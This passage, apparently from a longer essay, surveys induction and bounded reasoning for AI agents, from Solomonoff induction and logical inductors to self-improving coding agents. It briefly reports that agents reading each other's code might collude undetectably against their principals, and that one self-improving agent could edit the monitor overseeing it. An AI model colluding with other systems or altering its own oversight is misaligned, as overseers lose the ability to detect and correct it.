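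A newer attempt, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), lets programs query an oracle, an imaginary device, about the behaviour of other programs that use the same oracle. A program could query whether it will itself print 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite, so either definite answer would be false. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering such borderline queries at random, here with even odds, and the program then prints 1 exactly half the time. The class of predictors that use the oracle contains its own best member, which can learn a partial rule, such as "every even bit repeats the one before it", even when the odd bits follow no computable pattern. But Kusum notes that the old obstruction returns for any oracle whose answers are always definite. A computer cannot replace the reflective oracle either, because the best predictor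 would then be computable and Putnam's construction would defeat it.

### An ideal that designers can only approximate

Supporters of Solomonoff induction reply that an ideal can guide design even if nobody can reach it. Solomonoff called his method "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". A designer can approximate the ideal, which puts no limit on running time, by capping how long each program in the mixture runs and raising the cap as computers improve.

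*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) argues that this reply undermines another one that supporters need. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure length, and in a contrived language "ten 0s and then 1s forever" could be shorter than "0s forever". Supporters answer that the choice of language hardly matters in the long run, because the ideal predictors for any two languages almost surely converge as data accumulate. The proof requires that neither predictor assigns zero probability to anything to which the other assigns positive probability. Computable approximations can violate that condition, because each one assigns zero probability to its own bad sequence, while another may assign that sequence positive probability.

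Neth's example is a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. If ties go to 0, its bad sequence is all 0s. Another predictor might start with half its weight on fair flips and half on "0s forever". After ten 0s, the first predictor still gives another 0 a probability of 50%, while the second gives it 99.95%. If the 0s continue, their predictions never converge. More data only raise the probability that the second predictor gives to the 0s going on forever, while the first keeps that probability at zero.

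If designers accepted only approximations that agree on what is impossible, all of them would rule out the same computable sequences from the start, when the aim was to rule out none. A supporter might also say that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximations only estimate it. Neth doubts that any physical system can have an uncomputable prior, since such a system can represent and act on only a computable one. This doubt seems right for an AI agent, which is a program.

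Sterkenburg thinks that Solomonoff's gold standard gives designers very little guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it under some choice of programming language and time limits. In his view, the only guidance left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. The coin example suggests that this is good advice, but it doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory, and a designer can't use it to decide which hypotheses to add next.

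Sterkenburg would rather have designers study the assumptions built into their methods, and he connects this to the "no free lunch" results in machine learning. In a simple case, all binary sequences of a given length get equal weight. After any beginning, half of the possible sequences continue with 0 and half with 1, so every predictor is right half the time on average. A method does better on some sequences only by doing worse on others. The exact results depend on how learning problems and success are defined, and sufficiently weak definitions allow a free lunch. Most of the sequences in the equal-weight average also have no pattern, so a designer may not care about failing on them. Putnam's theorem is harder to dismiss on that ground, because each sequence it uses to defeat a method follows a rule that a program could use to predict it.

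### Why freedom to change is no escape

Putnam proved that for each fixed computable method, there is a sequence that another computable method predicts better. The second method also has a sequence it predicts badly, but Putnam did not find a single sequence that defeats every method. This might seem to support letting an agent change its method when it does badly.

An agent that switches between procedures faces the same limit. For example, an agent might start with Laplace's rule and switch to the alternating rule once that rule would have encoded the data so far in 20 fewer bits. The program that contains both rules and the test for switching is itself a computable predictor, so the three steps produce a bad sequence for it too. The same holds if the agent invents new methods or rewrites its own code, provided that a computable rule governs the changes, because the starting program and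 the data then determine every later version. Legg's result applies to the starting program, so an agent that begins as a short program still fails on some sequence about as simple as that program, even after rewriting itself a thousand times. Random choices don't help, since the construction can always use the bit that the agent is less likely to predict.

Putnam thought there was an exception, a method that waits for people to propose hypotheses and predicts with the first one on the list that fits all the data so far. It will learn any computable pattern that someone eventually proposes. Sterkenburg replies that Putnam is comparing a method that receives outside help with one that doesn't. A Bayesian agent could also accept proposed hypotheses, and if the program that generates the proposals counts as part of Putnam's method, the theorem applies to the whole. Either method has a version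 that learns any given computable pattern, but no single computable version learns them all.

It is an open question whether human invention could supply something that no program could. Either way, hypotheses from people are useful to an agent, because people can notice patterns that that particular agent would miss. Designers can keep the update rule fixed and still use those hypotheses, as long as they leave a way to add them to the hypothesis class.

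The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a self-changing agent to a fixed one, or the reverse. Two agents can both have bad sequences and still differ greatly in how many useful patterns they learn and how quickly. Bad sequences matter most when something in the environment is trying to defeat the agent. A rival with a copy of the agent's code could deliberately generate one by running the code and reversing each prediction, which would take hardly more computing power than the agent uses.

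### The cost of exact updating

An agent can run out of computing time on problems that nobody designed to defeat it. Suppose it reasons about n yes-or-no variables, such as whether each part of a machine works. A full probability table has 2ⁿ entries, one for each combination of answers, and the simplest form of exact updating goes through every entry that fits the evidence.

A Bayesian network avoids writing out the full table. It is a diagram in which arrows run from variables to the ones they directly influence, and each variable has its own small table. If each variable has at most three direct influences, its table needs at most eight numbers.

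| Yes-or-no variables | Entries in the full table | Time to read them at a billion a second | Numbers in the network, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond | 80 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 seconds | 240 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 480 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years | 800 |

A model with a short description doesn't guarantee a fast calculation. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a large family of problems with no known fast method. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof encodes logical formulas as networks. For example, in the formula "(A or B) and (not-A or C)", A, B and C can be fair coin flips, with further variables recording whether each bracket is true and whether the whole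 formula is true. Four of the eight combinations of flips make the formula true, so it is true with probability 1/2. For any formula, this probability is above zero exactly when at least one combination makes the formula true. With hundreds of flips, finding out whether such a combination exists can be extremely hard.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard, even if the answer may be off by almost 0.5. This is surprising, because an answer of 50% is never off by more than 0.5. The reason is that an agent could use even such crude answers to solve the formula:

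1. Tell the network that the formula is true, and request the probability of A, to within 0.49.
2. If the answer is 0.5 or more, the real probability of A is above zero, so some solution has A true. If the answer is lower, some solution has A false.
3. Fix A accordingly, and do the same for B, then C, and so on.

If the formula has a solution, this finds one with one query per variable. Randomised methods face the same difficulty unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

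These results concern the worst networks, and many others are much easier. *Probabilistic Inference*, a textbook chapter, describes exact methods that exploit independence between variables and work well when a network has few interconnections. In 1997, Dagum and Luby gave a fast randomised method for networks without extreme probabilities. The formula network has extreme probabilities everywhere, because each bracket is certainly true or certainly false once the flips are known. Huggins observes that the difficulty comes from relationships that are close to deterministic. This is a problem for an agent that reasons about software, mathematics or the rules of a game, where such relationships are common.

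Finding only the single most probable explanation, instead of a full set of probabilities, is also hard in general. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves this even for networks whose description grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

### What a practical Bayesian agent runs

Agents that lack the computing resources for exact updating usually approximate it in one of three ways. One is sampling, as in the earlier simulation of a million pumps. About 978 of the million would get three flags in a row, which is enough to estimate how many of those are cracked. If the evidence had a probability of one in a billion, the million cases would probably contain no match. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a more refined method, moves in small random steps from one explanation to another and spends more time on the probable ones. It can still take a very long time to reach a good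 explanation that is far from where it started.

Variational inference replaces the true posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. In the example of the cracked seal and the puddle, each had a probability of 50% at first, and they usually occurred together. If the family contains only distributions in which the two are independent, the closest member still correctly gives each of them 50%, but it omits the link between the crack and the puddle. If the agent keeps this approximation as its belief and then finds a puddle, it will leave the probability of a crack at 50% when it should be 80%. The textbook chapter classes variational inference as a best-effort method, whereas some sampling methods guarantee, for example, an answer within 0.1 of the right one 95% of the time.

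Amortised inference trains a neural network on many simulated problems so that it can later turn evidence into an approximate posterior in one quick pass. Most of the computation happens during training, and the answers can be poor for evidence unlike the training data.

An agent that uses any of these is not a strict Bayesian, even if its designers describe it as one. Its beliefs depend on the number of samples, the simpler family or the training problems, as well as on the prior and the evidence. The betting and accuracy arguments for Bayes's rule apply to the exact posterior and don't automatically carry over to an estimate of it.

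The difference can be large even on an easy problem. Suppose the pump inspector simulates only 1,000 pumps before judging a flagged one. About 21 will be flagged, and on average one of those will be cracked. In 37% of runs, none of the flagged pumps will be cracked, and the inspector will estimate the probability of a crack as zero instead of 4.7%. If it uses zero as its new prior and only multiplies by likelihoods after that, further flags can't raise the estimate.

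## Fixed rules that choose among reasoning methods

The inspector who simulated only 1,000 pumps could have avoided a false estimate of zero by using a larger sample or by doing the exact calculation, which is trivial for one pump. On a harder problem, the exact calculation might take years, and sampling might be better. Designers who can't foresee which problems an agent will meet can let it choose among methods and fix only the rule it uses to choose. That rule can rely on each method's past record, on an estimate of what more thinking would be worth, or on a market in which methods bet against each other.

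### Weighting methods by their record

Suppose the inspector has two ways to predict whether a pump will fail within a week. One applies Bayes's rule to the seal test, and the other is a neural network trained on old repair records. For each pump, the inspector picks a method at random, with probabilities equal to the methods' current weights, and follows its verdict. A week later the inspector learns which verdict was right and adjusts both weights:

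new w(i) ∝ w(i) × e^(−η × loss(i))

Here loss(i) is method i's penalty in that round, between 0 and 1, and η is a learning rate that sets how heavily the inspector punishes a mistake. This is the multiplicative-weights update, a standard rule in the field of prediction with expert advice. Bayes's rule has the same form, because with logarithmic loss and η set to 1, the factor e^(−loss) is the probability that the method assigned to what happened. Smaller values of η give the tempered update that Grünwald and van Ommen used.

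With η = 0.69, each mistake halves a method's weight before rescaling. In the three rounds below, the network is wrong twice and then Bayes's rule is wrong once.

| Round | Weight of Bayes's rule | Weight of the network | Method that errs | Inspector's chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Network | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | Network | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | Bayes's rule | 80% |

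The inspector should expect 1.63 mistakes over the three rounds. The better method made one, so the expected regret is 0.63. With N methods and T rounds, the bound is:

expected regret ≤ (ln N) / η + ηT / 8

That comes to 1.26 here. The proof uses the sum of the weights, which start at 1 for each method and are not rescaled. The sum includes the best method's weight, so if that method's total loss is L*, the sum never falls below e^(−ηL*). Whenever the inspector is likely to err, methods with a lot of weight are erring, and the sum shrinks. If the inspector's total expected loss is L, the sum ends no higher than N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). The lower limit can't exceed the upper limit, and taking logarithms of both gives the bound.

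The bound holds for any data, even if an opponent who knows the weights picks the pumps. If the designer knows T in advance and chooses the best η, the bound becomes √(T ln N / 2). Over 10,000 pumps, that is at most 59 extra mistakes with two methods, 186 with a thousand and 263 with a million. A designer can therefore include many unproven methods, including discovered ones, and lose little accuracy.

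Sterkenburg compares this kind of guarantee to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will work, but hoped to show that it works whenever any method does. The parallel isn't exact, because a weighted mixture doesn't always converge on the right predictions when one of its members does, so the guarantee has to be about total loss.

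Computing time is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. To update the weights, the inspector must know what every method would have predicted, and running a million methods takes about a million times as long as running one. The inspector could run only the chosen method and learn only its loss, but the guarantee would be much weaker. A standard bound on the extra mistakes is then √(2TN ln N) for T pumps and N methods. Over 10,000 pumps, that is 167 with two methods and about 11,750 with a thousand, which is more than the number of pumps.

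An agent that uses multiplicative weights can also be slow to react when the best method changes. After 25 heads, the agent with two hypotheses about a coin needed 21 tails to return to even odds. In 1998 Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth analysed a remedy called fixed share, in which the agent redistributes a little weight after every round. If the coin agent takes 2% of each hypothesis's weight after every flip and splits the total equally between them, the losing hypothesis always keeps at least 1%. Six tails in a row are then enough to put the tails-heavy hypothesis ahead. A Bayesian could get the same behaviour by adding hypotheses about coins that change, but either way the designer has to guess how often changes happen.

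### Deciding whether to think longer

The multiplicative-weights rule takes no account of how long a method runs. The statistician I. J. Good used the name Type I rationality for maximising expected utility as if thinking were free, and Type II rationality for maximising it after counting the cost of thinking. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the second idea into a rule for metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computation or method to use next. The agent estimates the value of each computation c that it could run:

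value of c = expected utility of the action chosen after c − expected utility of the action it would choose now − cost of the time c takes

It runs the computation with the highest value, and acts once no computation has a value above zero.

Suppose a delivery agent must choose between two routes. Route A takes 60 minutes. After a glance at the map, the agent gives route B a 40% chance of taking 50 minutes and a 60% chance of taking 80. B therefore averages 68 minutes, and the agent would choose A if it left now. A careful calculation from the same map would show which of B's two times is right. There is a 40% chance that the agent would then switch to B and save 10 minutes, so the calculation saves 4 minutes on average. If it takes 3 minutes, its net value is 1 minute and the agent should do it. If it takes 6 minutes, its net value is −2 minutes and the agent should leave at once, even though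 more thought would, on average, find a faster route. If B could take only 65 or 80 minutes, the calculation would be useless however quick it was, because the agent would choose A either way.

An agent that evaluates computations one at a time can stop too soon. Suppose route A takes 55 minutes and route B has two stretches, each of which takes 25 or 40 minutes with equal probability. Calculating the time for only one stretch never changes the choice, because even if it takes 25 minutes, B still averages 57.5. Calculating both reveals that B takes 50 minutes one time in four, which saves 1.25 minutes on average. If each calculation takes half a minute, it is worth doing both, but an agent that evaluates each one separately would do neither. The agent could evaluate whole sequences of computations, but the number of sequences grows very quickly.

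This leads to a regress, because estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the delivery agent spends two minutes working out that a three-minute calculation would save one minute on balance, it loses a minute overall. Deciding whether the estimate is worth making also takes time, and so on without end.

One common answer is to stop at the first level with a crude rule that takes little computation. If the agent never plans for more than 5% of the expected journey, it can't waste more than three minutes on an hour's drive. Russell and Devika Subramanian, also a computer scientist, proposed a second answer, which is that designers look for the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment. They called this ideal bounded optimality. The agent runs that program and doesn't have to decide how long to deliberate. A third answer is for the agent to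 learn from thousands of past journeys when further planning was worth the time, which spreads the computation over all of them. The second and third answers depend on future problems resembling the ones that the designers or the training covered. None of the three gives the ideal amount of thinking, but an agent still benefits if choosing a method takes less time than the choice saves.

Metareasoning can also permanently exclude a good method. If the agent wrongly estimates that a new method would never change its decisions, it will never run it, so it won't discover the mistake. Designers can make the agent try neglected methods occasionally, but they then have to decide how much time it may spend on them.

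### Why Bayes's rule gives no account of thinking

The delivery agent gave route B a 40% chance of taking 50 minutes, although its map already determined the answer. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not yet computed. The value-of-computation formula depends on logical uncertainty, but standard probability theory does not allow it.

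*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π to show that the rules of probability don't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation not yet done. If the digit is a 7, that is true in every possible situation, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. Probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. A reasoner who sensibly gives the 7 a probability of 10% breaks the rules. Good had recognised this problem by 1950. The usual betting argument for following the rules doesn't help, since a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't.

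Demski found a problem with an obvious repair, which is to condition on each newly proved theorem. With many natural priors, someone who chooses which theorems to prove next can make the agent's probability for an undecided statement swing up and down forever.

Another idea is to define ideal probabilities for all of arithmetic and have the agent approximate them. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that some of these ideals can't be computed. A 1982 framework by the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. A formula that defined those probabilities would also pick out exactly the true statements, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula in the language of arithmetic can do. The probabilities therefore can't be defined in arithmetic, so a computer can't calculate them. Mercier and colleagues then try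 a weaker framework based on what is provable instead of what is true. Its probabilities can be defined in arithmetic but still can't be computed.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues get a computable method by allowing beliefs to be inconsistent at times, as long as nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money from the inconsistencies.

Their agent sets a price each day for every mathematical claim. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow theorem prover runs alongside, and by day n it might have found every theorem with a proof of up to n characters. The traders are programs that use all the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell. Each must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some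 fixed power of n, such as n³.

An agent is a logical inductor if its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, which requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. On any day, a trader's holdings have a value under each combination of truth values that the theorems proved so far leave open. A trader exploits the market if the lowest of these values never drops below some fixed level while the highest grows without limit.

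Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and the prover confirms it on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk. By day 100 the trader has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and the profit keeps growing, so these prices violate the criterion.

A trader can also profit without knowing which claims are true. Suppose the prover has established "A or B" but can never prove either one. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. These cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, whichever claim is true. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

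The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct works in three steps each day:

1. It takes the first n traders on a list of all polynomial-time traders and scales down their orders so that none can lose more than a set budget.
2. It adds the scaled orders together into one large trader, in which traders further down the list count for less.
3. It searches for prices at which this combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar, whatever the truth values turn out to be.

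The combined trader gains less than $1 in total over all days. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

The third step works only if suitable prices exist, and claims about the market itself could prevent that. One such claim is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance their orders. The rules therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. On a series of such claims, the prices approach 50 cents so closely that no trader can tell which side they will fall on.

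### What a logical inductor learns

Every price converges, because otherwise a trader who held at most one share at a time could profit from the swings, as the bookmaker does in Demski's argument. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

A logical inductor's probabilities also become accurate long before the proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and running it on the nth input takes far longer than n days. The inductor learns the pattern and, from some point on, assigns high probability by day n to the output for input n being 0, 1 or 2. If it can't find a usable pattern, as with very distant digits of π, it settles on the right frequency and assigns a probability of about 10% to a digit being 7.

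A logical inductor is also well calibrated, in the sense that about 80% of the claims it prices at 80 cents are true, provided that the proportion of true ones converges. If it doesn't converge, the agent can look badly calibrated even when its prices are right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one distant digit of π determines whether the claims in a block are all true or all false. The right price for each claim is 50 cents, but if a block of a billion turns out to be true, the agent will have given a billion true claims a probability of only 50%. If the agent learns whether earlier claims were true before it prices the next one, its average error goes to zero.

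Logical inductors eventually trust their own later beliefs. On the assumption that it will later assign a claim a probability above 95%, such an agent now assigns it at least about 95%, except for self-referring claims such as one about its own probability. Gödel's theorem rules out strong forms of self-trust for an agent that has to prove its own reasoning sound, a limit that also matters for proof-based self-modification. A logical inductor avoids this limit because it learns to trust itself from experience. That trust applies to the algorithm as mathematically defined, but not to the computer's actual future output, which a hardware fault could corrupt.

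Unlike a strict Bayesian, a logical inductor that wrongly gives a claim zero probability will also correct the error later. But it never becomes fully certain of a general truth that its theorem prover can't establish. If a program runs forever but nobody can prove it, the inductor learns not to expect it to stop within any computable number of steps, yet still gives some probability to its stopping eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit can also become certain of every general truth as it sees more of its instances.

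### Learning when no hypothesis is true

Demski interprets logical induction as generalising Bayesian learning to cases where no hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has to predict every observation, whereas a trader can improve the market's prices by using a single regularity, such as that a claim and its double negation should have the same price. The market can therefore have good properties even though no trader models the whole world.

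The coin agent illustrates the difference. When the coin was fair, its predicted probability of heads kept swinging between roughly 67% and 33%. When the prediction was near 67%, a trader could sell bets on heads for 67 cents, pay out $1 half the time, and gain 17 cents a flip on average until the price moved. The trader only needs to notice that events priced at 67 cents happen about half the time, and needs no hypothesis about the coin.

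When none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian mixture keeps its regret bound, but its beliefs are no longer guaranteed to settle or be calibrated. The market's beliefs are guaranteed to settle, and to be calibrated within the limits described above. The market also accepts evidence about any claim in any order, whereas the mixture predicts one observation after another. But the market has no simple formula like Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. Its new prices come from balancing all the traders' orders at once, and several sets of prices may balance them.

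### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm finds prices by trying one list after another, and it checks each list against every combination of truth values for the claims involved. With 100 claims, each list needs 2^100 checks, which is also the number of entries in the full probability table for 100 true-or-false variables.

The other difficulty is that no program can compute how long the agent must run before its price for a provable claim is reliable, and a faster computer would not remove it. A program that could compute this could also determine whether any given claim is provable, by running the market for that long and checking the price. No program can determine provability for every claim in arithmetic.

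The algorithm also does no metareasoning. It works through its list of traders even when the user cares about only one conjecture, and the user can't direct it to concentrate on that one. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate program could allocate computing time and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are related. They intend the algorithm as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff induction, and hope for practical versions that cover a narrow subject and use very fast traders and approximate prices. In 2016 nobody had tested whether such a version would work well.

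*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the theory to agents that can read each other's programs. An agent called FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set limit, that its opponent will cooperate. If the proof lies just beyond that limit, FairBot acts as if there were no proof at all. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the opponent cooperating and adjust it as the search continues. *Math for AI safety* also warns that agents that can read each other's programs might collude against the people they work for in ways humans could not detect.

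### What the outer rule can shut out

In the pump example, the designer fixes the pool of methods, the loss and the learning rate. In logical induction, the fixed parts are the class of traders, their order on the list and the theorem prover. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A designer could make the market faster by admitting only traders that run in n² steps. But no trader could then make the prices reflect a pattern that takes n³ steps to detect.

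A method in the pool can also have almost no influence for a long time. The hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, enters the combined trader at 1/2¹⁰¹ of its full size. However good it is, it has to grow enormously before it moves the prices. The order of the list therefore works much like a prior, and the designer chooses that order before knowing which traders are good.

A logical inductor has to treat everything its theorem prover outputs as true. If a bug makes the prover output a false theorem, traders who buy that theorem can only profit, and its price goes to $1. The market cannot detect that the prover is broken. A designer who expects such bugs would have to treat the prover's output as evidence about the theorem instead of as the truth.

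Putnam's theorem applies to all these schemes, because an agent that acts on today's weights or prices is still a computable predictor. Demski raises a more practical worry, that an outer level that judges everything beneath it may not itself be subject to human feedback.

That matters most when the outer rule measures the wrong thing. The pump inspector scores each method on how well it predicts failures within a week. Suppose a third method is excellent at predicting which seals will fail within a year, but raises some false alarms about the coming week. It loses weight with each false alarm and gets no credit for correctly predicting failures after that week. The inspector could wait a year before scoring each prediction, but would then learn nothing about any of the methods for the first year.

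## What discovered procedures gain in practice

The pump inspector could choose only among methods that somebody had supplied. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that produce their own methods, and the gains they have measured are often large. However, a "method" in these experiments can be anything from a new rule for learning from experience to a better tool for editing files, and only some of these methods are inference procedures.

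### A learning rule found by machine

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. It needs an update rule that turns each experience into a change in its behaviour, and people have usually written these rules by hand. A simple one has the agent predict its future score and correct the prediction by a tenth of each error, so an agent that expected 10 points and got 14 would expect 10.4 next time. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let a machine find both what to predict and how to correct it. Their system, DiscoRL, works as follows:

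1. Many agents each play their own game. Besides choosing actions, each agent outputs extra predictions to which the designers gave no meaning.
2. A neural network that all the agents share, called the meta-network, takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should adjust itself. It starts with random settings, so the first rule is useless.
3. The system measures how well the agents perform after learning this way. It then calculates which change to the meta-network would have made them perform better, and makes a small change in that direction.
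4. The agents learn by the altered rule, and the cycle repeats.

When the search ended, the researchers stopped changing the rule and used it to train new agents.

The search produced the first rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two other collections that the search had not used, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search to get a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. In these tests, the discovered rules beat the best existing ones or came close. The rules improved as the search included more varied games, and they also worked for agents much larger than those in the search. Some of the meaningless predictions had come to mean something, such as whether a large reward was coming or how undecided the agent would soon be about its next action.

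Discovering Disco57 took about 600 million steps in each game, or 34.2 billion in all, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same discovery procedure on a much smaller budget. The longest-lived agents in the Disco57 search played for 200 million steps, so the search used as much experience as 171 of them. A search this large makes sense only if many later agents will use the rule it finds.

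Those later agents may also face situations the search never covered. Each agent in the search had an environment to itself. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that in a cooperative game, every change to one agent alters what its teammate experiences, and the teammate's learning then alters what the first agent sees. DiscoRL's search did not reward a rule for coping with these mutual changes.

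Of the discovered procedures here, DiscoRL comes closest to replacing Bayes's rule, because it governs how evidence changes an agent. But the agents' predictions aren't probabilities of hypotheses, and the researchers scored how well the agents played, not how accurate their beliefs were. The rule was discovered, but it is still fixed, because an agent that learns by it can't change it.

### Agents that edit their own code

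A language-model agent consists of a model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let an agent rewrite that code while the models stayed the same. Most of the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a part that specialised in reasoning ran on OpenAI's o3-mini.

In each round, the agent attempts a set of programming tasks. The best version so far then reads the records of all earlier versions, picks an improvement and writes it into the code. The score used to choose the best version gives half its weight to accuracy and a quarter each to cost and speed. Saving a dollar per problem raises the score as much as gaining five percentage points of accuracy. The agent can edit its whole codebase, including the monitor that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or off task.

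The run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the agent's success rate rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 38% after round 4, 27% after round 8, 47% after round 9, 27% after round 13, 53% after round 14 and 51% at the end. With 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by seven points. A rise of more than 30 points is too large to be luck, but 53% is the best of 16 scores, and it was measured on the same tasks used to guide the changes.

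The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) had a stricter test. It is a practical version of the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The practical version tests its changes instead, and it keeps an archive of variants because changes to a mediocre agent may eventually produce an excellent one. It can edit its own code but not the rules for maintaining the archive or choosing which agents to modify next. *Hyperagents* reports that after 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. On the full Polyglot coding benchmark, most of which was new to the agent, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about two-thirds as large.

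The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems of this type. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself during a task.

### Editing the process that proposes edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a handwritten procedure to decide what the agent should try to improve next. That procedure suits coding, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at modifying itself. Reviewing papers well doesn't make an agent better at rewriting code, so *Hyperagents* makes the improvement procedure editable too. Its main experiments kept the underlying model, tasks, scoring and method of choosing parent agents fixed.

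Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark in 80 rounds, a gain similar to the older system's, so the extra freedom made little difference there. The team then gave several versions 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. One was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper, and the other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs.

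| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, built for coding | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure frozen | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The starting agent's score of zero on paper review is misleading, because the agent didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in that format would have scored about 50%. A hand-designed reviewing agent scored 63%, which is within the hyperagents' confidence interval of 59% to 75%. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant either. Still, it is useful that the hyperagents did about as well as a system engineers had customised for the job, without anyone having to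 customise them.

The team also tested whether the improvement procedure had got better. They took hyperagents from these runs, froze the procedure, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Agents that started with both the evolved procedure and the evolved task-solving code gained 63 percentage points. Those with only the evolved procedure gained 62, those with only the evolved task-solving code gained 10, and those with neither gained nothing. The improvements that carried over were mostly in record-keeping. The evolved procedure logged scores across versions and kept notes on what had gone wrong, such as a correction that had produced a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers.

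Some of the 63 points again came from fixing the answer format. The head start also mattered less when the team let the procedure keep changing for 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started from scratch then reached 61%, against 64% for those with the inherited code, and the difference was not significant. Hyperagents that started from an existing grader raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, and this smaller gain is probably the best guide to the benefit for a system that already works. The team accepts that none of these results establishes self-accelerating improvement.

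### Longer code for higher scores

In *RoboPhD*, Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026) had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, write agents for weaker models to run. In each round, three agents attempted the same 20 randomly chosen problems, and the results adjusted their Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude then studied the errors and wrote a new agent. Its only guidance on strategy was to use its judgment. Each search was limited to 1,500 evaluations, each of which was one agent attempting one problem. This allowed about 21 rounds.

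One benchmark was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The starting agent was 22 lines of code that sent each puzzle to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, in a single request. It solved 27.8% of the test puzzles. The final agent was 1,013 lines and solved 65.8% with the same model.

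Borthwick and colleagues gave two rival search methods the same starting agents and budget. Autoresearch makes changes one at a time and keeps those that help, while GEPA keeps a varied set of candidates, each of which is best at something. The table gives each agent's score, with its lines of code in brackets.

| Task | Start | RoboPhD | Autoresearch | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI puzzles | 27.8% (22) | 65.8% (1,013) | 54.2% (304) | 58.5% (366) |
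| Database queries | 52.2% (96) | 64.5% (602) | 60.7% (265) | 60.4% (498) |
| Questions on company filings | 17.7% (29) | 50.4% (825) | 48.2% (198) | 40.0% (207) |
| Cloud scheduling (lower cost is better) | $96.5 (31) | $90.7 (148) | $87.6 (87) | $89.3 (142) |

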